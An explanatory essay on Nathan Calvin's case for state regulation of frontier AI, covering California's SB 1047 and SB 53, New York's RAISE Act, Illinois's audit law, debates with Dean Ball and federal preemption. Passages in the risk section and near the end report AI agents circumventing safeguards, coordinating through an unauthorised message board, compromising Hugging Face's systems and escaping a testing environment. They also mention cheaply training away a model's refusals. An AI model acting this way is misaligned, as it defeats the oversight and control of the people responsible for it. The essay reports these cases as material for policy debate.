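# Nathan Calvin's case for regulating frontier AI at the state level

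## Who is Nathan Calvin, and why does he want the largest AI developers regulated?

Nathan Calvin is a lawyer in Washington, D.C., and a leading US advocate of state laws on the most powerful AI systems. According to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*, his employer's profile of him, he earned degrees in law and public policy at Stanford and spent a year as a technology policy fellow on the Senate Judiciary Committee. He then became senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation that studies large-scale risks from AI, where he worked with California state senator Scott Wiener on a bill, SB 1047. He is now general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded at 15. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center calls him "a central figure" behind SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047. The New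 Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 for his documents about SB 53.

Four state bills matter to his case:

- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which, by the summary in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), would have made developers of large models adopt safeguards against "catastrophic harm".
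- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's milder second attempt, which the California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented as good for innovation as well as for public safety.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which follows California's law closely, according to the law firm's note Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).
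- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which contains, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, the country's first requirement for annual independent audits of large AI developers.

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. These laws identify one mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The usual legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, and the strictest requirements apply to the large ones. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, while SB 53 set it at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

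SB 53 and the RAISE Act are transparency laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but do not prescribe how safe a model must be. Illinois adds a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer is doing what the law or its own safety plan requires. SB 1047 relied more on liability. It would have required developers to take reasonable care, the negligence-law term for the precautions a sensible person would have taken. Calvin did not propose strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm however careful it was. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could undo any of these statutes.

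### The argument for regulating at all

Calvin gave the fullest version of his argument in August 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He began with three dangers from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and AI systems that cause havoc on their own and evade human control. He did not claim that the models of 2024 could do these things, and said GPT-4 had turned out not to help bad actors much. But he argued that companies were about to train models with roughly a hundred times the compute, and that the people building them said they did not know what those models would be able to do.

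The danger of a technology does not by itself justify regulating its developer. Governments mostly leave email and the internet alone and go after people who misuse them, and Calvin accepts that approach for most uses of AI. He argued for an exception earlier in 2024, in a debate with Dean Ball on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. The Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025) says he later advised the White House on AI. Calvin said that nuclear policy does not consist of waiting for terrorists to use plutonium. People who enrich nuclear material have duties of their own, and he would say the same of laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

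Ball agreed with the framework but disputed where AI models fall in it. Unlike plutonium, they are a general-purpose technology that people use on their phones. Regulating models, he said, is "like regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". He preferred controls closer to the weapon, such as a new federal framework that requires federally funded life scientists to buy from DNA-synthesis suppliers that screen orders against known threats. Calvin liked that framework too. Ball probably has the stronger argument on biological weapons, since somebody must still physically make the pathogen. But a cyberattack needs no laboratory or supplier, so the AI developer is one of the few parties that can stop it early.

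The leading developers had already promised most of what SB 1047 asked for, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, but Calvin called relying on those promises a collective action problem. Companies may all prefer that everyone test carefully, but each gains by releasing before its rivals, so the promises are easy to drop under competitive pressure. He therefore wanted them written into law. He described SB 53 in the same terms a year later, saying that it "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies" (Encode, 2025).

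The debate's host, Nathan Labenz, asked who the bill was for if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already taking these precautions. Calvin said it was for those same companies later, as the race intensified, and for newcomers who might prefer to skip them. Ball could not see who these reckless newcomers were. He argued that a developer whose model took down the internet would face ruin and many lawsuits even without a new law, and that its shareholders knew this. Calvin replied that he did not want to depend on Mark Zuckerberg's mood on a given morning, and that investors who don't mind a founder's philosophy may still object to breaking the law.

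Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, argues for it in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* by claiming that companies failed to meet voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety to ship faster. But Revanur, Calvin's colleague, told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that many developers were already submitting safety plans voluntarily, and that the real gain from the California and New York laws was that states were building the capacity to regulate. If she is right, competition had not yet ended the main practice those laws codified. Calvin's argument still holds, but as a forecast of what companies will do under more pressure than they have faced so far.

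Calvin also argued that a government will be too late if it waits until the problem is "incredibly clear" before it sets up any regulatory machinery. Legislation is slow. SB 1047 had taken a year to get as far as it had, and Calvin said another of Wiener's bills, on car break-ins, needed about three attempts. Meanwhile, training compute was growing faster than exponentially. He later added a political reason, telling The New Republic that some companies want to embed themselves so fast that they can block any meaningful oversight by the time the public demands changes.

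Calvin answered those who wanted proof first by comparing precautions to insurance. People insure houses that are not certain to burn down, and he argued that "a few percent risk of a really bad outcome" likewise justifies some spending. He put the cost of the precautions at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to train, that precautions cost 5 percent of that, and that the model has a 3 percent chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $15 million, so the $5 million in precautions would pay for itself if it cut the chance of disaster by a third.

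The comparison with insurance is imperfect because insurance pays out after a fire whether or not it made the fire less likely, while a safety test is worth its cost only if it changes what happens. Insurers also set premiums using long records of fires. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the figure of a few percent is a judgement. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin, objected that developers bear the costs even if the risks never appear. He agreed but said the costs were small compared with the cost of training.

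### Ball's objections and Calvin's replies

Ball opposed the bill but accepted some of this. He thought an attack that took down electricity grids for a long time was worth worrying about, and he shared Calvin's uncertainty about where AI was going. But he doubted that a single statute could do much about it, and he questioned the bill's numbers. Even the $500 million threshold seemed low to him, because disabling one wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days might cross it.

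Ball had also never heard a scientific basis for the threshold of 10^26 operations. Calvin explained that it marked the generation after GPT-4, whose training had used about 10^25. Existing models looked safe enough, he said, but there were "warning signs" about later ones. Ball replied that people had said the same about GPT-4, GPT-3 and GPT-2 before each appeared, and called it "a vibes based argument". Calvin agreed that they had, but said it would still have been right to approach GPT-4 with an open mind. In his view, OpenAI had done what the bill asked when it tested the model, found that it could not do the worst things, and released it. In the August interview, he compared the threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which is arbitrary but lets drivers tell whether they are breaking it. He also admitted that some dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

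This concedes most of Ball's point. On Calvin's account, 10^26 is the limit of existing experience with models, and nobody had shown that danger starts there. The same reasoning would justify scrutiny of every later generation, however many earlier ones had proved harmless. Whether that is a defect depends on what crossing the threshold triggers, because ignorance of a model's risks is a decent reason to require a test but a poor reason to forbid the model.

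Ball's broader complaint was that people who worry about AI treat society as inert. If AI agents commit crimes online, he said, "society adapts". He argued that biological risk already existed without AI and that the bottlenecks governments should police lay elsewhere. He also suspected that the worries had formed before modern AI existed, when people imagined a pure reasoner that could infer general relativity from two frames of a falling apple, and had never quite caught up with the technology. Calvin answered that some researchers had become alarmed only after working with the newest models. He agreed that society adapts and wanted far more spent on defences against pandemics, but said that earlier technologies had given people longer to adjust.

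Ball and Calvin disagreed most plainly about the order of research and regulation. Ball wanted research to lead to technical standards, and those standards to lead to laws. He said SB 1047 instead left companies to work out safety for themselves, under threat of a lawsuit if the state disliked their answer. He also feared that the bill would slow the research by discouraging open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Calvin said he would love to have five years to write the rules properly but doubted there was that much time. Ball replied that nobody had made a compelling case for the deadline and that people had only pointed at charts and appealed to authority.

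The Illinois law of 2026 partly supports both sides of the debate. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges such wording too vague to guarantee that the audits work. Ball would have predicted this result from a law written before the standards were ready. But the standards were still not ready two years after the debate, so waiting for them would have delayed the law even longer.

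### What nuclear power teaches

Ball and Calvin both use the history of nuclear energy as a warning against overregulation. Ball said the United States created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after major incidents and in effect outlawed nuclear power. "There is no AI Chernobyl so far," he said, and if the country was going to do the same to AI, he would rather it waited for at least one concrete example of a major problem. Calvin draws the opposite conclusion about timing. In *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, he said in 2026 that if government does nothing, a Chernobyl or a Three Mile Island may follow, and "then you kind of boomerang into a complete other regime" in which the public tolerates almost no risk. He had warned companies in 2024 that rules written after a catastrophe would be less nuanced and less deferential than SB 1047.

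Ball's account of the history is not quite right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. This also complicates Calvin's argument, because the United States had a dedicated nuclear regulator and still got both the accident and the backlash. For early rules to prevent a backlash, they must either prevent the accident or persuade the public afterwards that someone competent was in charge. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53's approach, under which companies describe their precautions without having to prove that they work, "would not have prevented Chernobyl".

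Something like a boomerang occurred in June 2026, without a catastrophe. Bullock recounts that the Trump administration, after months of dismissing national security worries about AI, used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock describes an improvised response by a government that had no suitable law. This fits Calvin's prediction that neglect leads to abrupt and heavy intervention. It also happened more than five months after SB 53 took effect, so a state transparency law was not enough to prevent it.

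### The risk in 2026

The danger Calvin lists first has the weakest recent support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. That favours Ball's view that the bottlenecks lie outside the model. It does not settle the matter, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, people with some training might gain more than novices, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, the experiment does not support any 2024 claim that the next generation of models would put biological weapons within a layperson's reach.

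In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyberattack abilities Bullock calls unprecedented, and he credits it with a remarkable shift in Washington. The White House issued an executive order for a voluntary programme, under the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models before release. Officials also discussed making approval mandatory, as it is for drugs under the Food and Drug Administration. Asked about government vetting in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*, Calvin did not treat approval before release as sufficient, and said developers should also keep monitoring and modifying a model afterwards. The government's response is evidence only of what officials believed, and a model's ability to carry out attacks does not mean that any have occurred. But the administration changed course even though it had political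 reasons to play the danger down.

Loss of control was the most speculative of the three dangers in 2024, but by 2026 there was a reported case of it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cites reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, circumvented safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawmakers, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, have a cause to advance and were relaying what others had reported. Ball had asked for one concrete example of a major problem before anyone legislated. If the reports are right, the break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to one than anything Calvin could cite in their debate, though the lawmakers describe no harm close to 50 serious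 injuries or $1 billion in damage.

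## Why should states act instead of waiting for Congress?

Calvin would prefer that Congress regulate frontier AI. When 80,000 Hours asked him in August 2024 whether rules like SB 1047's belonged at the federal level, he said "that would be much better". He added that Congress could later override California's law with a uniform national standard, which he would welcome. But after his year in the Senate, he did not expect Congress to act soon. He agreed when Rodriguez summarized his position as being that state rules were better than nothing.

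Calvin's main evidence was data privacy. Members of Congress had talked for years about passing a privacy law without doing so, while California had passed one. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed SB 1047, and Calvin said this was partly because she thought the federal government should handle the matter. He replied that California had also moved first on green energy, and that anyone relying on Congress "might be waiting a very long time". He had worked at both the state and federal levels, and thought the states offered far more opportunity to change policy.

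Rodriguez asked why California needed a law when President Biden's executive order covered similar ground. Calvin answered in part that a statute would last longer. A new president could drop the order, he said, and the Supreme Court had grown wary of presidents who act without clear authority from Congress. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A state statute would have remained in force. Congress could still override state AI laws, and the House passed a bill to do so a few months later.

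### How one state can reach the whole market

Calvin argues that California's power to regulate AI comes from its consumers, and that the presence of Silicon Valley matters much less. A state has broad authority over the products sold inside it, and SB 1047 would have covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. A large developer wants to keep its California customers and offer one product everywhere, so it is likely to follow California's rules in the other 49 states too. New York, Texas and Florida could use their markets in the same way. Rodriguez recognised this as the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to apply European Union rules worldwide.

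Calvin's precedent was Proposition 12, a ballot measure that bans the sale of pork in California if the pigs were kept in very small cages, even in other states. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the measure in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Calvin took the ruling to mean that a state may set conditions on what companies sell there, even when meeting them requires changes elsewhere. He added that such a law must not be protectionist and that the decision was close.

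The Proposition 12 ruling was close. Five of the nine justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The producers lost because one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh that burden against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. An AI developer could argue that safety benefits are easier to weigh against such a burden than moral benefits are. The ruling therefore helps Calvin's case but doesn't guarantee that a demanding AI law would survive.

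Calvin admitted that a state's leverage has limits. If Montana pushed too hard, a company might stop selling there, so a state has to match its demands to its size. Whistleblower protections and other labour rules cover only employees who work in the state. Location can also matter when a state sues a company before any harm has occurred. He thought these limits changed a state's leverage by percentages, "not like orders of magnitude".

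He also saw "some fair points" in Anthropic's doubts about whether California could run a new AI regulator well, given the money and technical staff it would need. This may be the more serious limit, because California can use its big market to make a company file a safety plan but still needs people who can judge whether the plan is any good. Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, thinks complex regulation of this kind will have to be federal for that reason. His example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety plan.

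### Can a state regulate a model without regulating everyone's?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, accepts most of this account of how state power works but objects to the result. He argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that a farmer can afford to build separate pens for the pork that goes to California, but a developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for the state, because each one takes months and can cost a billion dollars. So when a state changes how a developer trains its model, the whole country gets the changed model and waits through any delay. Frazier would leave the development of frontier models to the federal government and let states regulate how people use them.

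Frazier is right about training, and Calvin's argument relies on much the same fact. But the strength of Frazier's objection depends on what a state requires. A developer can meet the disclosure rules of California, New York and Illinois, and undergo the Illinois audit, without retraining anything. SB 1047 came closer to what Frazier fears, since its duty of reasonable care might have led a developer to change a model or hold it back. Even then, a single model could satisfy several states if they required different levels of the same precaution, because the developer could meet the strictest version. Only incompatible requirements would prevent this, and the three frontier laws don't impose any.

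In September 2026, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This is a harder case for Calvin's theory because, if Florida succeeded, one state would halt work that affects customers in all the others. The theory explains why Florida has the leverage to try, but not when a state should refrain.

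Frazier also argues that *Ross* does not protect laws like these. He says the Court tolerates some spillover between states, but Proposition 12 did not make producers overhaul their whole process, and it did not change the pork itself. That is a reasonable argument for distinguishing a later case from *Ross*, but the Court did not make it the test, and it refused to strike down a state law merely because the law had large effects elsewhere.

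Frazier's most direct answer to Calvin is that Congress's inaction on a national problem does not entitle states to step in. He bases this on the Founders' reasons for replacing the Articles of Confederation, under which states interfered with one another's trade. But states today regulate many products that Congress has left unregulated, and Frazier's rule would leave frontier development without any AI-specific law until Congress acted. He wants Congress to act, but his essay has no good answer to Calvin's question of what to do in the meantime.

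#### The democratic objection

Frazier also argues that if California effectively sets the rules for frontier models, people in Ohio are governed without their consent by legislators they cannot vote out. He says California's size should not matter, since Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the Founding and that gave it no right to govern Delaware.

Relying on market size has a real drawback, which is that Ohioans can't vote out the California legislators whose rules affect them. This matters less because Ohioans do elect members of Congress, who can override California whenever they have the votes. Calvin had said he would welcome a national standard imposed this way. With no law at all, the executives of a few companies decide how carefully to test a model that everyone will use, and Ohioans can't vote them out either. Still, a Congress that is too divided to act hasn't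 consented to anything, so the objection keeps some force for as long as the deadlock lasts.

#### The patchwork objection

The most common complaint about state AI laws is that a company following dozens of different ones must spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on something else. Lawmakers proposed over 1,200 AI-related measures in 2025 and passed more than 180, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

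But that count covers AI law of every kind, and very little of it concerns catastrophic risk from frontier models. Only California, New York and Illinois had such laws by the summer of 2026, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. So far, then, a frontier developer faces mostly the same requirements in all three states, plus an audit in Illinois. The patchwork objection applies more to state AI law as a whole than to the laws Calvin worked on.

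The uniformity weakens a common argument for state action, though. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Schneier and Sanders praise the states as places to test and compare approaches before Congress settles on one. The more closely the states copy one another to spare companies a patchwork of rules, the less Congress can learn from them. The three laws are nearly identical, and the Illinois audit is so far the main experiment.

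### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

The laws converged by design. In spring 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the company's plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would lobby big states to "mirror each other" until their laws amounted to a national standard, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". He thought California and New York would regulate anyway, so the only open question was how.

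Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, which Calvin had cited as a problem that Congress failed to address and California did. Lehane saw it as a success for the industry, whose lobbyists had secured near-identical privacy laws in one state after another. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they kept people from suing over violations. Both accounts can be true, since states did act where Congress would not, and the companies they were regulating had a large part in deciding what the laws contained.

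Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53, and had weakened New York's law by pressing Governor Hochul to align it with California's. He was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit provisions, because he would have expected it to push for a copy of California's and New York's laws, without audits. OpenAI's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" to him, while its support for the Illinois bill looked more like a deliberate reset.

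This complicates his argument about leverage. Because a large state can impose rules on the whole industry, the industry has good reason to concentrate its lobbying on a few large states. Lehane said that governors were "incredibly important" to the effort, and a company that persuades two or three of them can influence the rules for everybody. Governor Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder engineers his decisions on AI. Even so, OpenAI found the resulting standard acceptable, and that standard is probably weaker than the one Calvin would have written.

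### What Congress has done

Calvin predicted that Congress would be slow to act, but for most of 2025 it was trying to stop the states from acting. The House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which, in Bullock's words, would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". Encode publicised a letter against the moratorium signed by 260 state lawmakers, with at least one from every state. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weak evidence of support for frontier regulation in particular, because SB 53 was not yet law and many of the moratorium's opponents cared more about deepfakes, scams and children's safety.

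By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress. LawAI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed because of polarisation, the Senate filibuster and the number of interest groups that any deal would have to satisfy. Congress dropped the provision after state legislators and attorneys general strongly opposed it, according to a coalition letter in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*.

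President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois followed in July. Trump's order was limited by the same weakness Calvin had seen in Biden's, the lack of a statute behind it.

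#### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have set federal requirements for frontier developers on transparency, incident reporting and audits. In return, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

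Bullock calls the draft's rules for developers the best federal framework yet proposed, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations that no state agency could match. But he thinks Congress should reject the draft as written. No federal statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating" to preempt state law, and he expects courts to judge a state law by what it does in practice, whatever its wording. He thinks they would then strike down much more than the three frontier laws, almost certainly including Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly some states' child-safety rules for chatbots. The draft would also block new state laws through 2029, just as more capable models might make them necessary.

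Bullock supports his reading with *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), another case about California pigs. Federal law already barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court overturned a state ban on selling certain meat because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". So a state can regulate distant producers by controlling sales, as Calvin says, but only as long as Congress hasn't barred it from doing so.

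Bullock would accept Congress overriding state laws on catastrophic risk if it replaced them with federal rules that were at least as strong. He says a bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Calvin said in 2024 that he wanted something close to this.

Encode took a harder line, backing a petition while Trahan was still negotiating that urged her not to cosponsor any bill that banned state AI laws. Adam Billen, its co-executive director, said that freezing Massachusetts's efforts would leave children and workers more exposed to harm. Calvin has campaigned on the same side. A notice for a Harvard talk, which Encode reproduces, lists "the push against federal preemption of state AI regulation" among his subjects. That need not contradict his earlier answer, because he had welcomed a federal law that replaced California's with a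 national standard, and the 2025 moratorium offered no standard. It is less clear how the June draft fits that answer, because it offered a serious standard but also overrode state laws on subjects the standard did not cover.

#### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Its uniform national standard covers transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. If it preempts state law only on those subjects, it comes much closer to the trade Bullock proposed.

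The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

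The Senate made no more progress. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, Lau and colleagues report, and on the 29th leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with President Trump. In October, Democrats in both chambers proposed rival plans, including a framework for catastrophic risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More than two years after Calvin warned of a long wait, the companies had again made voluntary commitments in Washington, while their binding duties came from state law.

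### Did the states prompt Congress?

Bullock found that the June federal draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53, a California law that large developers were already following. This is better evidence that state laws influenced the federal bills than the fact that the state laws came first, which proves little by itself.

The state laws probably also gave Democrats something to bargain with. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have imposed no duties on developers in return. After it failed, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and the bill he eventually backed imposed substantial duties on developers. WLF argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise. If so, each new state law gave opponents of a patchwork of state rules another reason to accept federal rules in exchange for uniformity. Obernolte's office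 cites the patchwork as a reason for the FRONTIER Act.

The urgency seems to have come from new AI capabilities. Trahan wrote that Mythos and its cyberattack abilities had moved her to support the bill. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Congress also didn't depend on the states for every idea. In autumn 2025, months before Mythos, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed testing the most advanced models before release (Fortune, 2026), and none of the three state laws goes that far. Most likely, the states shaped what the bipartisan House bills contained, while new AI capabilities largely determined when members of Congress were ready to support them.

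States have helped bring about a federal technology law before. Dozens had debated and enacted laws against sexual deepfakes before Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, and New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) thinks their efforts undoubtedly helped. With privacy, many states passed laws and the industry adapted to them, but Congress never passed its own.

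## Should a state law rely on liability or on disclosure?

Calvin worked on two California bills that used different legal tools: SB 1047 relied largely on liability, while SB 53 relies on disclosure.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write a safety plan before it began training a very large model. The developer also had to protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

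Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Similarly serious harms also counted. But a developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

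From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and a court order.

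### Calvin's case for liability

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the duty at the centre of the bill already existed in negligence law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others. He saw no exception for software. He thought companies had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. That statute is a specific exemption, and no general rule excuses a harm because a computer caused it.

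He also rejected the argument that open-source licences shield developers from lawsuits because they usually disclaim liability. A licence binds only the developer and the person who accepts it. A hospital that loses its computers in an attack never accepted the licence, so it can still sue.

Calvin liked liability partly because people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If a model harms nobody, its developer owes no damages, so a company that thinks the risks are imaginary should expect to pay none. But as Rodriguez objected, the bill's precautions would have cost money whatever happened, and the Attorney General could have acted on an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

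Rodriguez asked about the common comparison between holding an AI developer liable and suing an engine manufacturer over a car accident. Calvin found it useful up to a point. He thought the manufacturer should be liable if its engine explodes when a driver misuses the car and a reasonable alternative design would not.

### A guardrail that anyone can remove

Calvin's main example was a future version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In his scenario, Meta tests the model and learns that it can easily find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to refuse requests to do this and publishes it. Somebody then removes the refusals "for a very small amount of money" and causes a catastrophe.

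Meta could hardly call this unforeseeable. Labenz pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that researchers at FAR AI, a safety research group, had undone such refusals with very little extra training. Extra training could remove them even when the person doing it did not intend to.

Suppose the attack does $600 million in damage. American courts often assess negligence with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Say that keeping the model's parameters private would have cost Meta $10 million and cut the chance of such an attack from 4 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 3 percent of $600 million, or $18 million, so Meta would have been negligent under this rule to publish them. If the precaution had cost $30 million, Meta would not have been negligent, even though the victims would have lost just as much.

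Strict liability would make Meta pay in both cases. A pure disclosure law would require only that Meta tell the truth about its precautions and follow its published plan.

| What the developer did | Negligence | Strict liability | Disclosure law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the danger and relied on a weak guardrail | Probably pays for the damage | Pays for the damage | Pays nothing if its disclosures were accurate and it followed its plan |
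| Tested carefully but missed the danger | Probably pays nothing | Pays for the damage | Pays nothing |
| Found the danger and lied about it | Probably pays for the damage | Pays for the damage | Pays a penalty for the lie |

Victims would find a negligence case harder to win than the table suggests. Courts can be reluctant to blame a company for a stranger's deliberate crime, and they often refuse damages for purely financial losses. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. These limits are a good reason to add rules that apply before anything goes wrong, as SB 1047 did.

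The bill extended the developer's duties to modified copies of a model, but it included further-trained copies only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that oddly left out a copy whose guardrail someone had trained away for $1,000. The bill also covered attacks that the original model "materially enabled", and the Attorney General would probably have had to argue that this was one.

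### Ball's objections to the duty of care

Ball's complaint that the bill put law before standards applied most strongly to its duty of care. He said that without agreed standards, the bill amounted to having developers "sign a document that allows you to be sued", and he compared it to European regulation. He also doubted that it added much, because he expected lawsuits after a catastrophe with or without it.

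Calvin replied that companies were already unsure what they would owe if somebody modified their model and misused it, and that a statute naming sensible precautions would give them a better idea of what reasonable care meant. He admitted that it offered no formal safe harbour, so a company that took every listed step could still lose in court. In the August interview he added that a duty written into a statute is harder for companies to overlook than one they must piece together from court cases.

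Ball's two objections are hard to reconcile. If the lack of standards makes SB 1047 unfair, then the ordinary lawsuits he was content to rely on are unfair too, because juries in those cases would have even less guidance. His stronger point is that such lawsuits would go ahead without the bill, so Calvin has to show that the extra clarity was worth having.

Under the bill's final text, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The comparison with other developers comes closest to the standard Ball wanted, but the leading companies would be setting that standard for each other. If they all relaxed their precautions together, each would still look normal. However, the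 bill made none of these considerations decisive, and under negligence law a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, as Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios.

### The veto and the working group

In his veto message, Newsom mainly criticised which models the bill covered. He wrote that it applied only to the most expensive ones, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for clear and severe consequences for bad actors.

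Newsom's veto message did not include an objection to liability or to the duty of reasonable care. But Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the liability and kept a compute threshold, the feature Newsom had criticised most. At a hearing in July 2025, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce complained that, despite Newsom's warning, SB 53 still focused on the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model. The published reasons for the veto therefore do not by themselves explain the change of approach.

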